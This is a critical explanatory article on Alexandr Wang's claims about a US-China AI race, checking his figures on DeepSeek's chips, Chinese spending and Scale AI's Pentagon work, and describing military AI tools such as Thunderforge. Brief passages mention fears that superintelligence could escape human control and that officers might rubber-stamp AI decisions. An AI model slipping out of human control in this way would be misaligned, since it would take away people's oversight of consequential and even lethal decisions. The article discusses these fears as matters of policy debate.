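# Alexandr Wang's Posts on X about the US-China AI Race

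## Who Alexandr Wang is and what his account covers

Alexandr Wang is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the data-labelling company Scale AI in 2016 and has led Meta's AI work since June 2025. He posts often on X (formerly Twitter). There, and in a letter to President Trump, congressional testimony, interviews and a co-written paper, he has argued that the United States and China are competing to lead in artificial intelligence and that the leader will gain lasting power. Wang calls this competition, usually known as the AI race, an "AI war", and he thinks the United States has to win it.

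Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents, immigrants from China, worked as physicists at the national laboratory. He programmed for the question-and-answer site Quora as a teenager, briefly attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and dropped out at 19 to start Scale with Lucy Guo, whom he knew from Quora.

### Scale AI and its customers

Data labelling is paid human work that turns raw material into examples an AI model can learn from. For a self-driving car, someone draws a box around each pedestrian and cyclist in a camera frame. After enough frames, the model can find them by itself. For chatbots, people write good answers to sample questions, or pick the better of two answers from the same system. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Scale began with cars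 and added chatbots later. Much of the work went to freelancers in countries such as the Philippines, India and Venezuela, and pay for some tasks fell below one cent.

In a January 2022 announcement, Scale AI listed Toyota, General Motors, Samsung, PayPal, the US Army and the US Air Force among its customers. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were also customers. According to Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*, Scale helped develop almost every leading model in the industry. Meta is praising its own executive, but the customer list makes the claim believable.

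According to the same 2022 announcement, the Pentagon had selected Scale under an agreement with a ceiling of $249 million, a figure that has been repeated ever since. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the subject, lists the agreement among Scale's lucrative government contracts and describes it as a $249 million deal that the company "received".

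The description is misleading. A blanket purchase agreement settles terms in advance so that agencies can order quickly, but it doesn't commit anyone to order anything. JAIC, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave such agreements to 79 vendors, with a ceiling of up to $15 million for each award. In February 2022 another software company, DataRobot (2022), announced a JAIC agreement with the same $249 million ceiling, which suggests that the figure covered the whole programme rather than either company. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, a procurement database's entry for Scale's agreement, lists $0 in orders as of April 2025. The database may be incomplete, but it would have to be missing a lot of orders for the real total to be anywhere near $249 million.

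Scale did have military business, and it grew. In September 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a different agreement with the company, worth up to $100 million, and in May 2026 it raised the limit to $500 million. In *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, Harris (2026), Scale's head of defence, attributed the increase to demand above the original limit and named the Army, Navy and Marine Corps as customers. Another Scale executive gave the same account in Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The $500 million is again a maximum, not a payment, though this time the armed services were placing orders.

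Wang became a familiar figure in Washington over the same years. He testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee in July 2023. In February 2025 he met Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the leaders of Britain, France and India. At a hearing that April he asked Congress for a "national AI data reserve", enough electricity for data centres, and protection from a patchwork of state AI laws. Neal Dunn, a Republican congressman from Florida, told him, "You're becoming a regular up here," The Japan Times reported. Scale also hired Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer in Trump's first administration, as a managing director in 2021. Kratsios later went back to the White House as one of Trump's senior AI appointees.

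### The move to Meta

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and made Wang its first chief AI officer, as Fortune (2026) reported. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly double its valuation a year earlier. Scale planned to pass part of the money to its shareholders. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's `AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) put Wang's cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion. He stopped running Scale but kept a seat on its board. The newsletter article *Meta Befriends Scale AI* likened the terms to earlier deals between Microsoft and Inflection AI and between Google and Character.AI, in which a large company paid a start-up and hired its head.

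Meta needed help because its latest family of models, Llama 4, had gone badly that spring. At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Zuckerberg's memo to staff named 11 researchers whom Meta had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Fortune (2025) reported rumours of $100 million pay offers. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. On 8 September it launched Muse, a personal agent that can book flights, shop and send email for its user.

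Both jobs gave Wang a stake in the policies he recommends. At Scale he sold data and testing to the government, and officials would be better customers if they believed that the country was falling behind China for lack of good data. A national data reserve would presumably need companies to prepare the data. At Meta he runs a laboratory that uses enormous amounts of electricity and would much prefer one federal rulebook to fifty state ones. Meta spends money to promote that preference. According to Transformer, it has launched two super PACs, which spend money on elections, and it funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose 2025 advertisements warned of an AI race with China. Meta also owns nearly half of Scale, so Wang still has some connection to the defence business.

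None of this means he is wrong. His beliefs could easily have led him to the business, since a person who thinks Chinese military AI is dangerous has a good reason to sell AI to the Pentagon. He could also see what the leading laboratories were buying, which taught him things most commentators don't know. Still, it seems reasonable to want evidence from somebody with less at stake when he makes claims about how strong China is or what Washington should buy.

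### The account

Wang posts as @alexandr_wang. SuperX, an analytics vendor, reports that he has 953,000 followers. The count is undated but must be from after June 2025, because the accompanying profile lists him as Meta's chief AI officer. He writes about product launches, hiring, policy and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), and he jokes a lot.

China is only one of his subjects, and the share of his posts about it varies. SuperX describes his posts as a mix that includes "geopolitical concern," but gives no figure for it.

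Almost none of Wang's posts in September 2026 were about China. Business Insider counted more than 300 posts, nearly 20 a day, between the launch of Muse on 8 September and 24 September. Most were memes and nearly all were about Muse, according to a summary of the count on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), *Meta首席AI官连发300条推文，为Muse造势并嘲讽对手* (2026). Because the count covers a product launch, it is a poor guide to how often he wrote about China in earlier years.

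Those September posts give a fair idea of the account's tone at the time. Wang reposted praise from other technology executives, put Muse's mascot (a plush creature that looks a bit like a smiling sloth) into current jokes, and called a rival agent, Instinct, "Insect". He insisted that he wrote all of it himself, without a social media team. 凤凰网 noted that he posted nothing over the same period on Threads, Meta's own competitor to X. He also dared Muse users to save $1,000 with the product. Dina (2026), in *Meta’s AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000*, pointed out that many of the replies came from Meta staff and that nobody had independently checked the savings. By October he was admitting that ideas for Muse memes distracted him during company meetings (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang says he was distracted by meme ideas*, 2026).

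His tone changed sharply in November 2026, when he warned that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

Many of Wang's posts on X about China survive only where a news outlet quoted them. A quotation is decent evidence that he wrote the words, but much weaker evidence of what he was replying to or whether he qualified the point a minute later. Reporters also tend to pick posts that are alarming or funny, so a collection of quoted posts will make the account look more preoccupied with China than it is.

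The posts also leave out most of Wang's reasoning, which is in his January 2025 letter to Trump, advertised on a full page of The Washington Post, and in his testimony, his interviews and the paper. These sources are easy to confuse. For example, some of his best-known remarks about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek come from a television interview in Davos, not X. The difference matters a little when judging his remarks, because an unprepared answer to an interviewer deserves more leeway than a statement he prepared for Congress.

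### Where the idea of an AI race came from

Wang did not originate the idea of a US-China AI race. Transformer traces American fears of losing one to 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a "New Generation AI Development Plan" with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence contractors and technology companies quickly took up the theme. In 2018, Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

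In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had created under the chairmanship of Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. The commission wanted more federal money for AI research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter limits on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls, which are rules limiting the advanced chips and chip-making machinery that companies may sell to China. (Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research institutes that in its account shaped this policy. Its history is critical of the race idea all the same.)

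The controls are meant to limit access to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working in parallel and constantly exchanging results, so the speed of the connections between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, introduced its Hopper generation of chips in 2022. Three Hopper chips come up repeatedly in arguments about China. The H100 is the full version, and the 2022 rules barred its sale to China. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips, which kept it within the limits until the government tightened them in October 2023. The H20 followed, with much less processing power. The rules have changed several times since then. A claim that a Chinese company owns "Hopper chips" could therefore refer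 to smuggled chips or legally purchased ones, depending on the chip model and the date.

US officials have also disagreed about what winning would involve. The Biden administration aimed to limit China's access to compute so that it could not reach the most powerful AI first. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is an argument for selling more chips abroad. An industry association that represents Meta, Amazon and Microsoft has opposed stronger export controls.

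Open-weight models complicate both approaches. Training an AI model sets the values of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and alter it, though the developer may still keep the training data and methods secret. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and customs inspections can't stop them from crossing borders. Meta's Llama models were for a while the best-known examples. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. Wang's advertisement to Trump ran the next day.

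## The claim that America must win an AI war

Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. The next day he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." He also posted a copy on X, according to TechCrunch's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang has published an open letter lobbying Trump*. A QR code in the advertisement linked to the open letter on Scale AI's website.

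Wang's argument is in the letter, though the slogan got the attention. He wrote that Chinese AI models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He also wrote that China's government was spending about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use, and that Washington was dividing its own AI money badly. He concluded that Washington had to change course within Trump's first 100 days.

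### The five steps and the meaning of winning

Wang asked Trump to do five things:

1. Divide federal AI spending roughly as technology companies divide theirs, then match and exceed what China spends on "fielding and implementing" AI.
2. Set up a task force to review the regulations that affect AI workers. (Wang cited estimates of up to 50 million new jobs and $15.7 trillion of world output by 2030.)
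3. Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, mainly by putting government data into a form that AI systems can use.
4. Launch a plan to produce the cheapest energy and electricity in the world.
5. Regulate AI sector by sector according to its use, and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop tests for AI systems.

None of the proposals in Wang's letter would slow China down. He didn't ask for tighter export controls, although two days later he said on television that the existing ones would hold Chinese laboratories back from then on. Most of what he asked for, such as cheap electricity and usable government data, would be worth having even if China had no AI industry.

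He never defined victory. Wars usually end, but he closed the letter by talking about maintaining a lead, which a country can always lose later. He was clearer about his priorities in an interview with the news site Semafor, reported by Albergotti (2025) in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." He also wanted standards that would prevent major harms.

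He came closer to defining victory a month later in Qatar, where he predicted that nearly every country would build its AI on either the American or the Chinese "technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software underneath an application. Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) quoted him as saying that the critical question was which ideologies were "baked into the technology". On this view, the United States wins if other countries choose its products. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), adopted much the same idea, predicting that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards.

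But Wang also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to four years. By AGI he meant a system that could use a computer as well as a person and do the job of a very capable remote worker. If the race is for AGI, reaching it first may matter far more than market share, and the two goals can conflict. For example, selling advanced chips abroad spreads the American stack but also gives other countries the means to build rival systems.

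### Had China closed the gap?

Wang had some evidence for his first premise. On 23 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told CNBC that DeepSeek's model was "the top performing, or roughly on par with the best American models" (Newsio, 2025, reposting CNBC's story). Scale released Humanity's Last Exam the same day, a test of the hardest questions professors could devise from their own research. No model scored above 10%, and DeepSeek's R1 was among the leaders.

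Others at Davos disagreed. Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, thought the United States was "probably a year-plus ahead in models", according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025). She also had a stake in the answer, and may have been thinking of models Google hadn't released.

Two more detailed assessments fall in between. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House committee, Allen (2025) judged DeepSeek's January models comparable to the best American models of the previous summer, roughly half a year earlier. Allen had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon before moving to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis accepted that R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1, which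 was only four months old. But they noted that DeepSeek hadn't mentioned the benchmarks on which R1 wasn't leading, and that OpenAI had already shown results from a much stronger model, o3.

Patel and his colleagues attributed the speed to the newness of reasoning models like R1 and o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. They said developers could still make large gains with fairly little compute, and expected the lag between American and Chinese models to grow again as those easy gains ran out.

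So Wang was right that the gap had fallen below a year, at least among released models. "Roughly on par" was fair for some tests but too generous overall. The small gap also didn't mean that China was about to take the lead. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), which considered funding, talent, regulation and compute as well as models, concluded that China was unlikely to sustainably surpass the United States by 2030, China's target date.

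### The 50,000 chips

The CNBC interviewer asked Wang about a boast he kept hearing from Chinese executives, that they had nearly caught up even though they couldn't buy the best chips. Wang replied that they had more of those chips than people thought. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, adding that the company couldn't talk about them because of American export controls (GoTranscript's transcript of the interview). Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the exchange on X (McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*).

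Neither of them gave any evidence. DeepSeek said that it had acquired 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before the export controls, and that it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on H800s (Fortune, 2025). Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* reports that Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully" compliant with the export rules, though Nvidia probably would not have volunteered the information if its chips were reaching China illegally.

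A week after the interview, Patel and colleagues published an estimate that looks at first like confirmation. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but they warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". Allen later gave the full breakdown:

| Chip | Estimated number | Could a Chinese company buy it legally? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 10,000 | Never |
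| H800 | about 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 30,000 | Yes, as of January 2025 |

Wang gave the same total as SemiAnalysis but got the type of chip wrong. He had probably heard some version of the Hopper estimate and assumed all the chips were H100s, though he does not appear to have explained publicly where his number came from. If the SemiAnalysis breakdown is right, he overstated the number of banned chips by a factor of five. The estimate relies on anonymous industry sources. DeepSeek also shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading.

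Ten thousand smuggled H100s would still be a serious breach, and later evidence makes smuggling on that scale plausible. Allen told Congress in April 2025 that large H100 smuggling operations had been running since early 2024. He cited reporters at The Information, who had interviewed participants in eight networks that had completed deals worth more than $100 million. When inspectors were due, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. Allen also mentioned Chinese news reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

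However, he thought DeepSeek's account of V3 was credible. Many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks are what a team would invent to get around the H800's slow connections. A company with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to develop them. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, but it doesn't rule out that the company had H100s elsewhere.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many people took this to be the cost of building R1 and compared it with the hundreds of millions that American companies spend.

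The calculation is fine, but it covers only the final training run of V3. DeepSeek stated in its paper that it had left out "prior research and ablation experiments", the latter being tests in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it mattered. It had run hundreds of experiments before settling on the final run. The figure also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, salaries, and the cost of buying the machines rather than renting them by the hour. Patel and colleagues put the total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at another $944 million.

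The final run is also weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek owned. About 1,900 H800s could have completed its 2.788 million chip-hours in two months, and 10,000 could have done so in 12 days. DeepSeek could therefore have told the truth about the run while owning far more hardware than it admitted.

Wang's broader point that DeepSeek's success depended on more compute than the public realised still holds, but his explanation that the company was hiding banned chips accounts for only part of that compute. DeepSeek got much of the rest because regulators were slow. Nvidia made export versions of its chips by blowing fuses on finished ones to reduce their connection speed, which took far less time than American officials had expected. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't block the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more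 than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to 31 October 2023.

### Ten times as much, or three?

Wang gave no source in the letter for his claim that China outspends the United States tenfold on AI "implementation and adoption". Eighteen months earlier, in July 2023, he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the Chinese government was spending three times as much as the American government on AI, Fox News reported.

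Wang (2023) gave his evidence in a written statement to a Senate forum that December. He put the Chinese government's AI spending for the year at $14.75 billion and President Biden's request at $5.5 billion. The first figure is about 2.7 times the second, which is probably where "three times" came from.

The Chinese number covers spending in China's whole AI industry, including private companies, not just government spending. It matches a forecast by the market research firm IDC, reported in CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023). Wang had compared an entire national market with one government's budget request. IDC also estimated that China's $14.75 billion was only about 10% of the world total, which gives little reason to think the United States was being outspent.

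In the same statement, Wang claimed that China "proportionally" spent "10x more" than the United States on military AI in 2020. He cited *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of Chinese military purchasing by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET reviewed more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and analysed 343 AI contracts. It estimated that the Chinese military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The upper estimate was $2.7 billion, and the range was about the same as American military spending on AI, according to The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat*.

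"Proportionally" presumably means as a share of each country's defence budget. But if the two militaries spent similar amounts on AI, a tenfold difference in shares would require the American defence budget to be ten times China's, and it was far smaller than that. Wang may have had another calculation in mind, but it seems more likely that a shaky military ratio from 2023 lost its qualifier and became a claim about all government adoption of AI in 2025.

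Nobody outside the Chinese government knows the real total. The military certainly makes secret purchases, and local governments and state banks spend money that is hard to classify. Wang could therefore be right that Beijing spends more, but the available estimates don't support a tenfold difference. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* reported on an earlier CSET study that put Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 at a few billion dollars, similar to planned American spending. People in Washington also spent years repeating an American general's 2018 projection that the Chinese government would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020, which nobody ever substantiated.

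American private investment in AI, however, passed $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's, according to QOSHE's *America builds AI, China uses it to transform systems* (2026). Wang might answer, correctly, that private investment doesn't put AI into government offices.

Wang has a better case on adoption if the ratio is set aside. Wang (2025) complained to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that federal agencies had identified over 1,700 uses for AI but had not made meaningful progress on any of them, while the Chinese military had signed 81 contracts with language-model companies in half a year. China is also far ahead in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Factory robots are an imperfect measure, since many repeat fixed movements and involve little AI.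 The same article cites a McKinsey survey that found nearly equal use of AI among organisations generally, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.

### Who should pay for data?

Wang complained about how Washington divides its money, using four more numbers without a source. He wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government puts roughly 90% into algorithms. He told Albergotti that by algorithms he meant things like academic and theoretical research.

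The 30% looks high. If it applied to the $109 billion of American private investment in 2024, about $33 billion would have gone to data. Scale, which supplied many of the leading laboratories, paid the workers on its labelling marketplace nearly $500 million worldwide that year. This check is rough, because companies also license data, buy from Scale's competitors and employ their own staff, but that other spending would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

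Even if the numbers are right, it isn't obvious that a government should spend like a technology company. Companies buy compute and data to make products they can sell. Governments pay for basic research partly because companies underinvest in it, and a government that copied the industry's budget would duplicate much of what the industry already does. Wang's argument is stronger for agencies that want to use AI than for those that fund science, because an agency with decades of disorganised records can't do much with a good model until someone sorts them.

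In December 2023 Wang asked Congress for $500 million to create AI-ready datasets and $100 million for testing AI. His company, Scale, sells both, so it could well receive some of that money. In January 2025 he told Albergotti it was "undeniable" that a country's computing capacity would directly determine the strength of its AI. In April he told the House committee that whichever country "wins on data will almost certainly win the AI race". A country could need both, but Wang's emphasis had moved from computing capacity to data, which Scale sold.

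Wang gives a different account of his motives. He told Albergotti that he wrote to Trump because the incoming administration wanted to move fast and was asking the industry for ideas: "They're listening." He traces his patriotism to Los Alamos, and his concern about China to a trip to China at an investor's invitation, when he saw the authorities using computer vision to suppress the population. He has given both 2018 and 2019 as the year of the trip. Albergotti thought that, given the stakes, dismissing such proposals as self-interested hype would be a "huge mistake."

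That point has some merit. If Wang cared only about Scale's revenue, he would not have put 60% of the money into compute, which Scale didn't sell. But high stakes are a reason to check his figures more carefully, and several of them don't hold up.

### The audience in Doha

On 23 February 2025 Wang defended the slogan on stage at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. His interviewer, Felix Salmon of Axios, asked the audience to raise their hands if they agreed that America must win the AI war. Axios counted fewer than half a dozen in favour and said almost everyone else who voted disagreed. *America's AI war* (2025), published by the Turkish public broadcaster's TRT World, reported two in favour. The TRT article is openly hostile to Wang, but the two reports agree on the essentials.

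Salmon asked what exactly America was fighting for. According to TRT, Wang avoided the question and talked about the two technology stacks. Salmon then brought up Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. He asked whether a country in Africa or the Middle East had a good option if using American technology exposed its data to Washington and using Chinese technology exposed it to Beijing. Wang replied that American technology was better and closer to the values of free speech. He also conceded to the audience that AI should reflect cultural differences between countries.

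A show of hands at a conference is weak evidence, and a mostly non-American crowd was unlikely to want America to win a war of any kind. Americans could reasonably ignore the result if winning meant having the most capable models, but it's harder to ignore if winning means persuading other countries to build on American technology, because the audience would then be the customers. Dislike of the slogan evidently didn't prevent sales, though, since Qatar's government signed a five-year agreement with Scale the same day.

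### Is China running the same race?

Transformer opened its 2026 history of the race story with Wang's advertisement and made two criticisms of the story as a whole. One is that it gets China wrong. American officials often assume that Beijing is racing towards AGI, but China's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, above all to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains only a cautious line about exploring paths to general AI, and the government hasn't gathered the country's compute into one place, as a serious state AGI project would probably require.

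The other criticism is that the story serves the people who tell it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

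Transformer has interests of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses on global catastrophic risks, and people who worry about those risks tend to favour the international cooperation that the article recommends. But Coefficient Giving also has close links with Anthropic, which the article criticises for helping to promote the race.

A defender of Wang could reply that companies' goals matter as well as government plans. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI. These companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from private funding and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek came within months of the American leaders on a comparatively small budget and without a state AGI project. Two countries can end up in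 a race because their companies are racing, whatever their governments intended. Beijing could also change its mind quickly if AGI began to look close.

Wang's second defence is that the article's first criticism largely doesn't apply to his letter. He complained there that China was putting AI to use faster, and didn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Three months later he cited the AI+ Initiative to Congress as evidence. His view of what Beijing is trying to do is fairly close to Transformer's. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* also says that China's advantage is in rapid deployment rather than research.

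This defence makes "war" an odd word to choose. If AI resembles electricity, a country that adopts it slowly will be poorer than it could have been, but not because its neighbour adopted it faster. The case for organising federal data or building power stations would be just as good without an enemy. Wang needs the enemy for the part of his argument about armed conflict, where one side's gain can be the other's loss.

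The word may also do harm. Transformer reported that, at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance". The participant said the line had made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and China had announced its own ambition to lead the world in AI eight years earlier. But if officials on each side use the other's slogans to justify going faster, they could create a real race even if the original description was wrong.

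## Military AI and deterrence

Wang's case for treating AI as a war is mostly about armed conflict. He makes three claims there and tends to slide from one to another:

- AI helps military staffs plan and analyse intelligence.
- The army that adopts AI fastest will win.
- Whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else.

Within a few weeks, an army could test the claim about planning by giving the same problem to staffs with and without the AI tool and having judges grade the plans without knowing which staffs used it. Showing that fast adopters win would require a record of real wars and a way to separate the effect of AI from other causes of victory. Nobody can test in advance whether superintelligence would bring dominance, so that claim depends on reasoning about how fast a lead would grow and whether rivals could interfere.

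### Thunderforge and Defense Llama

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project to use language models in military planning. Microsoft supplies models, and the defence company Anduril supplies Lattice, software that combines data from drones and other sensors. The first users are the American military commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

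Military planners feed documents and data into Thunderforge. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) says the military wanted it to produce summaries, draft plans and orders, and automated wargames that compare the risks of each option. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) criticising a plan and flagging weaknesses that people had missed. For a plan to resupply an island base, one agent might check the shipping schedule while another looked for exposure to missiles. The human planners would then decide what to change. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) says the agents would work "always under human oversight".

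Wang explained the project's appeal in May 2025 at CSIS, whose wargaming work with Scale had helped inspire it. In CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he said that manual planning was too slow. He argued that human planners have decades of experience, while AI agents have "thousands of years of context". This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because a model may have been trained on accounts of thousands of years of war, but it has no combat experience, and the most useful modern plans are secret.

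Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge tools in its June 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored download, now promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a description of the same material, reports a more specific finding by an unnamed "leading defense research organization" that teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups.

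Mission analysis is an early stage of planning, when a staff works out what its orders require and what forces it has. The staff develops and compares options later. Scale has therefore applied a result about one stage to the whole process. A control group is the right design, and the saving is plausible for work that is mostly reading documents. But without knowing who ran the test, how many teams took part or how their work was graded, it's hard to rely much on the number.

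In November 2024, Scale announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it trained further on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. Users on secure government systems can type in questions, perhaps about an adversary's weak points, and decide what to do with the written answers.

Scale's advertising for the launch showed the model suggesting bombs for destroying a concrete building with little collateral damage. Weapons specialists told The Intercept that the answer was worthless, partly because nobody should choose a bomb with so little information about the target. Scale replied that the example was only meant to show that the model could answer military questions. One advertisement is not a systematic test, though Scale presumably chose the example itself.

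Human review may not catch such mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety auditor quoted in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, warned that language models are highly inaccurate in work that requires precision and that keeping a "human in the loop" isn't always a meaningful safeguard. An officer can't check a summary of two thousand reports against the originals. Wang's successor at Scale, Jason Droege, also told Axios (2026) that AI is often too unreliable for mission-critical use. He has a commercial reason to say so, since Scale sells testing, but the admission is still notable because Scale also builds military planning tools.

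### Does the fastest army win?

In July 2023, Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that America's ability to adopt AI would define the future of warfare. Scale AI predicted in its Thunderforge announcement that the first nation to build AI fully into military decisions "will shape the history of the 21st century". *Agentic Warfare*, a report Scale published in January 2026 after Wang had left, compares the advantage to making three chess moves for each of the opponent's.

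Chess players can see the whole board, though. A commander with poor intelligence could use the extra moves to hit the wrong targets sooner.

The best evidence from a real war comes from the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Pentagon's AI and data systems had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He was reporting on his own programme. He described the time saved in targeting as "days into seconds" in one passage and "weeks to hours" in another, perhaps because he was describing different steps. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), commanders used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, the military's main targeting and data platform.

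This is good evidence that AI can speed up an air campaign, but much weaker evidence that speed wins wars. The United States was far stronger than Iran with or without AI, and the number of targets hit doesn't show how many were the right ones or whether hitting them achieved anything.

Wang co-wrote a more careful version of the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 AI commission. The paper points out that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second. The example suggests that adopting a weapon well matters more than adopting it first. Germany still lost the war, however, so the example does not show that adoption decides wars.

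Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, worries that military AI could cause a "flash war" that escalates too quickly for people to react. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the risk to stock trading, where automated systems have caused sudden crashes. Hendrycks and his co-authors share this concern and fear that human control could shrink to an officer clicking "accept, accept, accept".

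At CSIS, Wang argued for deploying military AI quickly but testing it first. He described running a model through perhaps a million simulated situations, then monitoring it in use for unexpected behavior. That seems sensible for a planning assistant, but when a model is used for targeting, operators may discover a mistake only after the strike.

### Autonomous weapons

Wang warned in Doha that China could use AI to overtake Western militaries, according to TechCrunch's *Web Summit attendees aren't buying Scale AI CEO’s push for America* (2025). One way it might try is by using fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

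Neither country's policy rules out autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it didn't require a person to approve every shot. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off and that killed indiscriminately, so it excluded most of the weapons an army would want to build. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

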